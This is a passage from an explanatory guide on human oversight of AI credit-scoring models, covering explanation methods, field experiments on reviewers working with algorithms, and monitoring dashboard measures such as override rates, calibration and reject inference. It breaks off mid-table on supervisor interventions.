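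LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, for example with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The bars show the weights in that sum. They describe how the model behaves for applications similar to this one, and they can change between runs because LIME alters the copies at random.

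People easily misread these weights. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a refused applicant whose credit score of 580 contributed −0.35, income of $28,000 −0.25 and debt of $10,000 −0.15, while length of employment contributed +0.10. The −0.25 doesn't show whether an income of $35,000 would have helped, because it compares the applicant's income with an unknown one. To find out, someone has to run the model again with the higher figure. A **counterfactual explanation** does this systematically and finds the smallest change that would flip the decision, as *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) explains.

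All these methods show how the model used a figure, but not whether the figure is true or whether the model should use it.

### Whether to show the AI's reasons

The best evidence in favour of pairing human reviewers with an algorithm comes from a field experiment on real loan applications, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025). Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either could or could not see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

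In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains how this happened. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right, and the gains came from the few cases where evaluators corrected it. Showing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree substantially more often, but it made their overrides more selective and effective.

A lender that tracks only its override rate can't tell whether overrides make decisions more accurate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, reviewers override 40, a rate of 4%. If 16 of those overrides are right and 24 are wrong, accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. If 28 are right and 12 are wrong, it rises by 1.6 points.

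The evaluators benefited from seeing self-contradiction, meaning that the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. For example, a recommendation to refuse a loan might list three loans repaid on time as a reason for concern. When evaluators saw such a conflict, they were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did. A general difference between how the evaluators and the algorithm judged cases also led to more disagreement, but it did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

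According to Lu, the overrides reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Lu does not give the size of these effects, so a lender cannot use them to predict how many wrong refusals a panel of reasons would prevent.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a related field experiment with a microlending platform in China, which found that reasons alone may not be enough. Some loan officers saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Others saw about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards and how often the applicant visited places such as shopping centres or hospitals.

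*Better together* (2025), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that nearly 12.8% of loans defaulted before the platform introduced AI. With the large set of facts, the default rate was 10.6% for loan officers alone and 5.2% for the AI alone. It fell to 3.1% when loan officers had both the large set and the AI's reasons. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that when loan officers had only the large set or only the AI's reasons, they did not improve on the AI's results.

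Lu and Zhang suggest that the reasons drew attention to unfamiliar facts, which the officers connected with others that had been overlooked. For example, the AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men. Officers who saw this reconsidered, and the gap between men and women shrank.

A default rate counts only bad approvals, and a lender can lower it by approving fewer people. Lu and Zhang also report that predictions became more accurate, so caution alone is less likely to explain the result. A European lender could not copy the large set of facts unchanged, since location data that show hospital visits may reveal a person's health.

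Outside these two experiments, the evidence is much less encouraging. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carry out 3,735 case reviews using five datasets, which included consumer credit, home-equity loans and real financial transactions. Each participant saw some cases with Shapley explanations and some without. None of the eight versions of the explanations made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The technical measures developers usually use to judge explanations, such as how faithfully they reflect the model, did not predict whether people found them clear or useful. A bank therefore learns little about the value of an explanation tool from a vendor's scores on those measures.

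Reasons can also change which decisions people override without helping them find errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022; final version at the CHI conference, 2024) showed this in an online experiment unrelated to lending, reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI.

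The researchers built two models that gave identical recommendations, one using gendered words and the other using words relevant to the job. They used LIME to select the words to highlight. Some participants saw the gendered words highlighted, others saw the job-related ones, and a third group saw no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither kind of explanation made people more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones.

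Participants' view of the AI's fairness did change. Those who saw gendered words highlighted considered it less fair and overrode it more, for instance by labeling more women as professors, whether or not that was correct. Those who saw job-related words highlighted considered it fairer and went along with its stereotyped mistakes. The recommendations were the same, so the highlighted words alone caused the difference. In lending, a list of reasonable-looking factors such as income and missed payments could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if the model's errors fall mostly on one group.

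Two studies with experienced staff add to the doubts. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service and argues that explanations can fix a counsellor's attention on the one factor that conflicts with their beliefs and draw it away from other relevant ones. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed innovation proposals. The research suggests that an AI's recommendation may lead to worse decisions with reasons than without them.

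*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that explanations rarely help a person working with an AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Its title suggests a likely reason, that people need some way to verify the answer. This may explain some of the differences between these results, since the Chinese loan officers with the large set of facts had plenty to check the AI's reasons against, while the people who read short biographies had very little. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because the fraud analysts also had case data and still did no better.

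It does suggest testing each reason on the screen by asking whether the reviewer can check it against other evidence. A reviewer can check "Income €0" against a payslip, but has nothing to check "Behavioural pattern score: high" against. If a language model turns the reasons into a fluent, convincing paragraph, it may remove the contradictions that helped Wang, Zhang and Lu's evaluators.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, European lenders will not be able to avoid the problem by leaving reasons out, because the people who oversee a credit model must be able to interpret its output correctly. But lenders can measure the effect of showing reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes working out how well anyone could possibly decide with the explanation, how much better that is than what people already achieve without it, and how much their decisions actually change when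 they get it. Reasons that only repeat what a reviewer has already read on the payslip cannot improve the decision.

### Whether the reviewer should answer first

A reviewer who sees "refuse, 14%" before opening the file may read the file as a case for refusal. Psychologists call this anchoring. Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants* recommends having people decide before they see the AI's answer, or at least delaying the answer, so that they think about the case for themselves.

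Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with loan specialists is a reason not to expect too much from having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's signal. They showed the AI's signal first in a random 10% of cases and the application first in the rest. The order had no systematic effect on decisions, and neither did asking participants for their own estimate before they saw the second piece of information. But with so few AI-first cases, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The specialists also tended to give the AI too little weight, while answering first is meant to keep reviewers from giving it too much.

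Independent answers can still be useful, as in the tiebreaker arrangement in *Beyond AI advice*, where a second person settled disagreements. They also give the lender a record it can't get any other way. If a reviewer writes "approve", sees the AI's "refuse" and changes to "refuse", the lender can later count how often reviewers abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's. Asking for a first answer on one file in ten would provide this record without slowing the other nine.

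### A fine-grained score or a coarse signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better with less detail. In October and November 2024 they recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years of experience. The specialists assessed simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international consumer lender. For each application they saw the loan amount, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three credit scores. They earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

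The AI was trained on data about 300,000 applicants, including whether they repaid. Every participant made ten decisions in each of five conditions, for a total of 7,450 decisions across all participants. In one condition, they had no AI. In another, they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

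| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's full estimate | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The signal at 50 was significantly better than every alternative, and participants decided about 7% faster with it than with the full estimate. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong refusals. The signals at 30 and 70 were no better than having no AI, so the gain depends on the threshold.

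Showing specialists less information can help because people don't combine information perfectly. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, and the AI estimates 55%. A specialist who trusts their own judgement too much will probably refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50", the applicant is grouped with people whose estimates are 80% or 95%, so the AI's estimate looks more favourable and the specialist is more likely to approve.

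The right threshold for a lender relying only on the AI is its break-even point, which depends on what the errors cost. In the experiment both errors cost the same, so the break-even point was a 50% chance of repayment. For the bank with the 9% cut-off on default risk, it is a 91% chance of repayment. If that bank set the signal at 50%, its reviewers would see a green light for nearly every applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the break-even point is close to the best threshold if small changes to the threshold have little effect on whether reviewers follow the signal, and if the cases in which they follow it resemble those in which they don't.

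The result has a serious limitation for oversight. The AI in the experiment had all the specialists' information, and following it every time would have been right in 82% of cases, compared with 66% for approving everyone. Even with the best signal, the specialists were right eight percentage points less often than the AI alone. The coarse signal helped because it made them follow the AI more often.

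At a real lender, the reviewer is there partly because they may know something the AI doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they had collected more soft information, which doesn't fit into a form. A signal that makes reviewers follow the AI more often would also have made it harder for an adviser to help the man with the severance payment. Coarse signals therefore suit routine files in which the reviewer sees only what the AI used. When the reviewer has talked to the applicant or has documents the system can't read, the score and its range are more useful, because they show how much new evidence it would take to change the decision.

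### Two refusals on the same screen

The following two applicants are invented. Both want to borrow €10,000, and the average applicant has a 4% risk of default.

| Part of the screen | Nurse | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse | Refuse |
| Risk of default (cut-off 9%) | 14% | 11% |
| Largest factor | Monthly income €310: +9 points | Credit history of 7 months: +5 points |
| Other factors | Existing debt €6,000: +1.5; nine years with employer: −1; no missed payments: −0.5; the rest: +1 | Two addresses in a year: +1.5; monthly income €3,900: −0.5; the rest: +1 |
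| Reason code | Income too low | Credit history too short |
| Policy flags | Checks complete, none | Checks complete, none |
| Documents | Payslip, bank statements | Payslip, bank statements, rental contracts |

The figures on the nurse's screen are inconsistent. Someone who earns €310 a month could hardly service €6,000 of debt without missing a payment, and nine years with a hospital doesn't fit that income either. The reviewer opens the payslip and finds €3,100, so somebody dropped a zero. The reviewer corrects the figure and reruns the model, which now gives 5%, and the recommendation changes to "approve". Correcting the income is better than only overriding the refusal, which would leave the wrong figure on file and could lead to another refusal later.

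In the engineer's case, the information on the screen is consistent. The payslip shows €3,900, the contracts confirm both addresses, and the credit history really is seven months long. Most people would also consider the reasons fair, so a careful reviewer has no grounds for an override and accepts the refusal.

The mistake is in the model, which overstates the default risk of people with short credit histories. Suppose the lender has approved 600 such applicants to whom the model gave an 8% risk of default, just below the cut-off. At that rate 48 would have defaulted, but only 24 did. If the model overstates the engineer's risk by the same factor, the real figure is about 5.5%, and the lender should have approved the loan. The reviewer has no way to know this, because the evidence is in the other 600 files.

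## What a monitoring dashboard shows across all decisions

The engineer's refusal looked sound on the case screen because the evidence against it was in 600 other files. A monitoring dashboard adds up decisions and outcomes across many customers, so a supervisor can find such evidence.

Banks built dashboards like this long before they used machine learning. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance that the agency withdrew in April 2026, divided the reports into two groups. Front-end reports compare current applicants with the people whose records developers used to build the model, and a bank can usually run them soon after launch. Back-end reports track the outcomes of loans and overrides, so a bank can't run them until the loans have aged.

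The looser guidance that replaced it, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, prescribes no measures and refers to performance thresholds that the bank itself has established. A lender therefore has to choose its own. Most would include something like these eight:

| Measure | Formula | First useful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approvals ÷ decided applications | Same day |
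| Score distribution | Sum over score bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share) | Weeks |
| Data-quality failures | Applications with a missing, impossible or contradictory input ÷ all applications | Same day |
| Early arrears | Loans from one month that are 30 days late within six months ÷ all loans from that month | Six months |
| Calibration | Actual defaults ÷ predicted defaults, for each score band | One to two years |
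| Approval ratio between groups | One group's approval rate ÷ the highest group's rate | Weeks |
| Override rate | Refusals above the cut-off ÷ applicants above it, and approvals below the cut-off ÷ applicants below it | Weeks |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 decisions, and the share the lender upholds | Weeks to months |

### Approval rates, scores and faulty data

The **approval rate** is the quickest way to notice a large fault, such as an update that makes the system refuse everyone with a foreign address. But it can hide a fault when another change offsets it. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants a day. An update then causes 20 wrong refusals a day, in the same week that an advertising campaign attracts better applicants and adds 20 approvals a day. The rate stays at 60%. It also stays the same if the page for uploading payslips breaks and a tenth of all customers give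 up, because people who never finish the form are not counted, so the supervisor needs to see the number of applications next to the rate.

The **score distribution** shows whether the lender is still seeing the kind of applicant it built the model for. The usual summary is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the scores into bands, notes what share of applicants fell into each band when it built the model, and compares this with the current shares:

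| Score band | Expected | Actual | (Actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × −0.405 = 0.041 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Highest | 30% | 40% | 0.10 × 0.288 = 0.029 |

The index is the sum of the last column, about 0.07. By convention, a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and more than 0.25 means a substantial one. A dashboard using these thresholds would show green, even though the lowest band has lost a third of its share.

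Risky applicants may have gone to a competitor, which is harmless, or staff may have learned which figures raise a score. The index would also be 0.07 if the shift had gone the other way and the lowest band had grown to 40%, so the supervisor has to look at the bands to see the direction.

The thresholds have little justification. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a rule of thumb by an author named Lewis. The rule does not account for the number of applicants or bands, both of which greatly affect how much the index varies by chance. With 1,000 applicants in three bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.006 only about one month in 20, so 0.07 is a real shift. With 100 applicants in ten bands, chance would push it above 0.10 in more than a third of months. The index also becomes infinite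 if a band is empty.

The review describes some alternatives. The simplest, the overlap, adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here it is 20 + 40 + 30 = 90%, which a manager can understand without statistical training. Another takes the largest relative change in any band, here 33%, and compares it with a limit that the lender sets according to how much it could lose. A third weights each band's shift by the band's size and typical variation. Here it gives 0.13, above the 0.10 that du Pisanie and colleagues suggest as an alert level, so it would have flagged the change that the standard index missed. However, that level is also a suggestion, based on simulated data.

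None of these measures distinguishes a change in customers from a change in how the lender measures them. In one of the review's examples, a new credit provider enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record for its marketing. Every applicant then has one more enquiry on file, so a model that counts enquiries rates them all as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

**Data-quality failures** are missing or wrong inputs. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits and examines many banks, warns in its credit-card examination manual (the text dates from 2007) that a wrong entry in a credit report makes the score wrong too, sometimes by a lot. Software easily finds an empty field or an age of 210. It does not find the nurse's income of €310, because the field contains a number and some people do earn that amount. To find errors like this, the lender has to compare a sample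 of inputs with the payslips.

The dashboard also misses substituted values. If the connection to the credit bureau fails and the system fills in the average score, no field is empty, so the failure count stays at zero. The dashboard should count every substituted value as a failure.

### Arrears and calibration

**Early arrears** are the first sign of how approved loans are doing. The lender should track the loans made in each month separately, because the overall rate can mislead when the business is growing. If 300 of 10,000 loans are late, the arrears rate is 3%. If the lender then makes 5,000 new loans, which are too new to be late, the rate falls to 2% even though no borrower is doing better. Early arrears are an imperfect guide to default. Some borrowers miss a payment only because they entered the wrong account number, and others pay on time for a year, then lose their job and default.

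**Calibration** compares the defaults that the model predicted with the defaults that occurred. For the 600 applicants with short credit histories, the model predicted 48 defaults and 24 occurred, a ratio of 0.5. The FDIC manual gives an example of underprediction. A credit bureau's chart predicts that one in 20 customers with a certain score will turn out bad, but five in 20 of the bank's customers with that score do. According to the manual, the bank most likely needs to recalibrate, which means adjusting the probability attached to each score.

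Many lenders instead monitor how well the model ranks applicants from safest to riskiest. The ranking can stay good while the model's probabilities become badly wrong. The OCC's guidance gave the example of a score of 200 that used to mean 60 good accounts for each bad one and now means 30. The default rate at that score has doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the odds halve at every other score too, the ranking is unchanged, and model developers often argue that such a model is still valid.

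Losses can also be far above plan when each score range performs almost exactly as predicted. The OCC described marketing campaigns in which this happened because people with weaker scores accepted the offer more often than expected, and people with stronger scores less often. A supervisor would miss this problem by checking only the score ranges, and would wrongly blame the model by checking only total losses.

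Checking calibration requires many loans. As du Pisanie and colleagues explain, a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% should expect five defaults in the outcome period. But anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. With 10,000 customers, the ordinary range is about 457 to 543 if defaults are independent, which they are not in a recession.

A correct average within a band can also hide two errors. Suppose the band at 8% contains the 600 borrowers with short histories, of whom 4% default, and 600 self-employed borrowers, of whom 12% default. Together they default at 8%, so the calibration chart looks perfect. To find such errors, the lender has to check calibration separately for groups it has reason to worry about.

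### Approval ratios between groups

To compare groups, the lender divides one group's approval rate by the highest group's rate. If it approves 45% of applicants in one group and 60% in another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.80 limit known as the four-fifths rule.

Lenders borrowed that limit from American employment law. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and cover hiring tests and promotions. Its future is doubtful even in employment. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines from January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that the commission had not yet issued a final rule.

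The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit discrimination regulation as of 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Comparing outcomes between groups can still be useful to a supervisor whatever the courts decide, because it is a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ and is separate from any legal theory about why they differ. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, made this point about hiring.

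One clear statistical weakness of the four-fifths rule is that it ignores the number of applicants. If the lender approves nine of 20 people in one group and 12 of 20 in the other, the ratio is again 0.75, but two groups with the same chance of approval would differ by at least three approvals about four times in ten. With 2,000 people in each group, the same gap of 15 percentage points would almost never arise by chance.

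The result also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 99% of one group and 90% of a second, the ratio of approval rates is 0.91 and the lender passes comfortably, even though it refuses people in the second group ten times as often.

Above all, the ratio does not show whether any decision was wrong. A gap between approval rates of 45% and 60% could reflect real differences in income and debt, or a model that overstates one group's risk. Checking calibration by group helps separate these explanations. If approved borrowers in the group with the lower approval rate default much less often than predicted, the model is probably too strict with them. This test covers only people who got a loan, which is a serious limitation when the concern is refusals. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most statistical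 methods for making predictions fairer do not address this problem. The test also requires knowing each applicant's group, which many lenders do not record.

### What an override rate can and cannot mean

The OCC's 1997 guidance recommended two separate **override rates**. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant who scored above the cut-off, and in a low-side override, it approves one who scored below it. The lender divides the number of overrides of each type by the number of applicants on that side of the cut-off.

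A combined override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are refusing more applicants or approving more. Suppose that each month 700 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 300 score below it. In March, reviewers refuse 35 of the 700 and approve 15 of the 300. In April, they refuse five and approve 45. The combined rate is 5% in both months, but the override rate below the cut-off has tripled from 5% to 15%, and the lender makes 740 loans instead of 680.

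The guidance also asked banks to sort overrides by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule management has set, informational overrides use a fact the model doesn't have, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". A new minimum-age rule would raise the high-side override rate, and without this split, reviewers would seem to have become stricter.

A dashboard should show borderline cases separately. Some banks send every application with a score between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst and leave these cases out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to treat 210 as the cut-off, so that each approval inside the band counts as a low-side override. This makes the override rate look alarming, but it also makes the bank check whether the borderline loans its analysts approve are repaid. The yellow cases in the German traffic-light system would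 count as borderline.

An override rate **near zero** has at least five possible explanations:

- The model is accurate, and reviewers check it and find little to correct.
- Reviewers have stopped checking.
- They find errors but lack the authority to act on them, like the German advisers facing a red light.
- Overriding takes so long, or needs so much justification, that they let small errors pass.
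- They correct errors in a way that the dashboard doesn't count.

The last explanation is easy to miss. When the reviewer corrected the nurse's income and reran the model, the recommendation changed to "approve", so the log shows no override even though the review prevented a wrong refusal. A dashboard should therefore count corrected inputs that changed a recommendation. To help separate the other explanations, the lender can measure the time spent per file and the share of files in which reviewers opened a document, and plant test cases among the real ones.

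A **high** override rate is just as ambiguous. Reviewers may be rightly correcting a model that has drifted or lacks an important fact, or they may be following hunches, like the credit department that turned down sound businesses because of an old default in their industry. The OCC accepted that overrides can rise temporarily when a bank moves from human judgement to a scoring system that staff don't yet trust. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, a news report on the guidance, mentioned another innocent cause, which is that a bank wants to expand one type of lending. But it also quoted a warning that frequent overrides make applicants more likely to face uneven criteria. The FDIC manual equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off.

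Neither agency gave a number for "high". The OCC told banks to set their own maximum, and said that the manuals for purchased models usually include one. A limit of 10% circulates among American bankers. BankersOnline, a trade website, described it as "word on the street" about what OCC examiners used, and said it was not in the written procedures.

The outcomes of overrides are more informative than their number. Suppose reviewers approve 300 applicants below the cut-off in a year, and the model gave them an average default risk of 12%, or 36 expected defaults. The 9% break-even point from the earlier example corresponds to 27. If only 18 of these borrowers default, the reviewers used information that the model lacked, and the lender should find out what it was and perhaps add it to the model. If 45 default, the overrides are costing the bank money.

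Supervisors cannot use repayment records to check high-side overrides, because refused applicants never receive a loan to repay. Reviewers who understand this have a reason to refuse applicants, since refusing too many can go undetected for years, while approving too many eventually shows up in the default figures.

**Complaints** partly fill this gap, since they come mostly from people the decision hurt. The number of complaints is a poor measure because it rises when the lender adds a complaint button to its app and stays low when customers assume that nothing can be done. The share that the lender upholds is more informative, and the text of the complaints can be the most useful part. If the man with the severance payment had written in, his letter would have described a fact that the form had no field for and that no number on the dashboard could have shown.

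### Why lending errors surface late

A borrower who cannot afford a loan may still make payments for months from savings or other credit. According to the OCC, lenders normally have to wait up to 18 to 24 months to see whether the applicants they accepted are creditworthy. The model relies on even older information, because its developers used data on people who applied two to three years before it went into use. If the lender then needs a new model, building and validating it takes another 12 to 24 months. Two and a half to four years can pass between the first bad decision and the model's replacement. A lender that approves 600 loans a day, 250 days a year, would make about 225,000 loans in the first 18 months.

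The economy can change during that time. According to the FDIC manual, a model built in good years may predict poorly in a recession, when people pay secured debts first and credit cards last. A card issuer's model could therefore fail even if its records of each customer's income and debts are correct.

Banks can get an earlier indication by **benchmarking**, which means comparing their model's predictions with those of a second model or a credit bureau's score for the same applicants. If the lender's model predicts a 3% default rate for a group and the bureau's score implies 9%, someone should find out why before the loans start to fail. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and benchmarking can miss errors that both models make because they were trained on similar borrowers.

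Wrong refusals usually go undetected, because the lender observes repayment only on loans it makes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes calculating errors from accepted applicants alone as the naive solution.

A monitoring dashboard can make a bad decision look like a success. Suppose the bank with the 9% break-even point becomes more cautious and refuses every applicant whose default risk is above 6%. Arrears and defaults fall. But an applicant with a 7% risk would have earned the bank €115 on average (93% of €500 minus 7% of €5,000). If the bank turns away 2,000 such people a year, it loses €230,000 in profit and refuses 1,860 people who would have repaid. The only sign on the dashboard is a lower approval rate, which management will have expected.

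### Finding out about refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to **approve a small random sample** of the people the model would refuse and see who repays. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data of this kind from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, regardless of score, and 66% of these loans went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. Of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad.

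About a third of the random sample repaid. Monedo's model therefore kept out many bad risks, and applicants as a group were far less likely to repay than the ordinary loan book suggested. Some of the borrowers who repaid would have passed the normal check anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

Such a sample is expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues' profit estimates assume an average loan of $375 at about 17% interest, and in one scenario the lender loses half of the debt on each default. Under those assumptions, a lender would lose about $80 per loan on a sample with a 66% default rate, or roughly $160,000 in total. The FDIC manual says that lending to people a bank would otherwise refuse, just to improve a model, is "cost-prohibitive and potentially detrimental".

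Sampling near the cut-off costs much less, because loans there come close to breaking even. With the €500 profit and €5,000 loss from before, an applicant with an 11% risk costs the bank €105 on average, so approving 500 of them at random would cost €52,500. The model predicts 55 defaults, though chance could plausibly put the number anywhere from 41 to 69. If the applicants' real risk is half the model's figure, as it was for the engineer, about 28 will default. That is well below the range, so the lender will know that something is wrong.

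The sample has to be random, so a reviewer must not remove the applicants who look weakest. The lender should still exclude anyone who fails a policy rule, such as the one on insolvency. Even so, about 55 people may end up with a debt they cannot repay because the bank wanted information, and the €52,500 does not include that harm. The lender also learns nothing from a sample near the cut-off about people far above it. An applicant with a 30% risk would cost €1,150 on average. The man with the severance payment probably scored in that range.

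A second remedy is **credit-bureau follow-up**. A year or two after refusing applicants, the lender asks a credit bureau whether they got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. This creates no new bad loans, but the lender must pay fees and needs a legal basis for keeping and looking up data about people who never became its customers. The answers are also incomplete. Another lender may have charged more or lent less, which changes the chance of default, and applicants whom every lender refused have no repayment record anywhere. If every lender makes the same mistake about parental leave, follow-up won't reveal it.

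The cheapest remedy is **reject inference**, in which the lender uses accepted applicants to estimate how similar refused applicants would have behaved. One version labels each refused applicant as good or bad depending on whether the current model's score passes a threshold. Another, called parcelling, divides refused applicants into score ranges and assumes a default rate for each, usually higher than among accepted borrowers with the same scores. Reweighting leaves out refused applicants and gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them.

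Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine methods against Monedo's random sample. For each, they trained a model and calculated the share of bad loans among the applicants it would have accepted:

| How the method treated refused applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Assumed that all of them would default | 31.4% |
| Labelled them by credit-bureau score | 25.1% |
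| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| The paper's own method, which labels a selected few | 22.1% |

Only three of the nine methods did better than ignoring the refused applicants, two of them by less than half a percentage point. The other six did worse. The bureau row is only weak evidence about bureau follow-up, because it is based on a score and not on the applicants' later repayment. The paper concludes that reject inference is a hard problem with modest potential.

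Inference helped far more with judging a model, which is the supervisor's task, than with building one. The paper's second method assigns each refused applicant a provisional probability of default, for example from the current model. It then simulates their outcomes many times and measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. One measure was how often a model rates a defaulter as riskier than someone who repays. Estimates from accepted loans alone were off by about 12 percentage points, compared with about one for the simulation. In a separate test with artificial data, the estimate from accepted loans was that 1.4% of future loans would go bad, when the real figure was 21%.

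The method is partly circular. If the current model overstates the risk of people with short credit histories, the simulation starts from those overstated risks and will tend to confirm that refusing these people was right. In the artificial tests, even quite inaccurate starting probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants, which supports using the method to estimate a model's overall performance. But there is no good substitute for lending to some refused applicants when the aim is to find a particular group that was wrongly refused.

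Overrides make it harder to infer how refused applicants would have repaid. When a reviewer refuses someone because of a fact the model never saw, accepted borrowers with the same recorded data are a poor guide to that person. In the simulations, once people had overridden more than about 20% of decisions, the paper's own training method did worse than an older technique that models approval and repayment together. To use any of these methods, a lender needs a complete log of overrides and the reasons for them.

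### Small groups and too many alerts

A hypothetical lender handles 10,000 applications a month and approves 60% of them. About 100 of the applicants are on parental leave. A change to the online form makes the system read their income as zero, and it refuses them all. About 60 people a month lose a loan they would otherwise have received. The overall approval rate falls from 60% to 59.4%, and nobody notices because it commonly moves by half a point from one month to the next. A dashboard that tracked applicants on parental leave separately would show their approval rate falling from 60% to zero.

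A lender can add lines to the dashboard for each region, sales channel, type of employment and so on. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's November 2026 framework, monitoring may likewise cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But some groups are too small for a separate line to work well. If only five applicants a month live on severance pay, it may take several months to distinguish a pattern of refusals from chance, and the lender would first have to know that such a group exists.

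More figures on a dashboard also mean more false alarms. With eight measures for each of 50 groups, a supervisor has 400 figures to watch every month. Suppose four of them reflect a real problem, and the alerts catch 80% of real problems but go off for 5% of healthy figures. The supervisor gets about three real alerts and 20 false ones. After a few months of finding nothing wrong six times out of seven, most people will investigate all alerts less carefully, including the real ones.

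Statistical tests alone can't decide when a dashboard should send an alert, because with enough customers they flag trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 applicants moves from 50% to 50.5%. By a standard test, chance would produce such a shift only about 15 times in 10,000, but hardly any lender would want an alert about it. An alert should require a change that is both unlikely to be chance and large enough to matter.

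It also helps to require the same figure to cross its threshold two months in a row before triggering an alert. This cuts the 20 false alerts to about one, assuming that chance movements in one month don't carry over to the next, and reduces the real ones only from about 3.2 to 2.6. But it delays alerts by a month, during which another 60 parents may lose their loans. Waiting therefore makes sense for slow, reversible problems, while an immediate alert makes sense when a group's approvals collapse, especially if the supervisor can pause the automatic refusals while someone investigates.

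Finally, an alert is of little use if nobody can work out the cause. The OCC's guidance recommended a "portfolio chronology log", a dated list of events that might affect lending, and noted that many banks didn't keep one. The log could include software updates, new forms, marketing campaigns, policy changes and a competitor's arrival. If approvals for parents on leave drop to zero on 3 March and the log shows a new version of the income form on 2 March, a supervisor knows to check the form first and can identify which applications to reopen.

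## What a supervisor can change, stop or reverse

In the parental-leave example, the supervisor used the dashboard and the event log to trace the problem to a new version of the income form. The supervisor now has to stop the wrong refusals, with options ranging from changing one decision to shutting down the whole system. Gaube and colleagues point out that to intervene, people must be able both to recognise that something is wrong and to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

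### Seven ways to intervene

None of the rules described so far assigns these powers to particular jobs. The following division would suit a medium-sized lender:

| Intervention | Who may authorise it | Time to take effect | Main cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one case | Reviewer | Minutes | Reviewer's time | Both decisions, the reason and the document behind it |
| Hold a batch | Supervisor on duty | Minutes | Customers wait | List of cases, times of hold and release |
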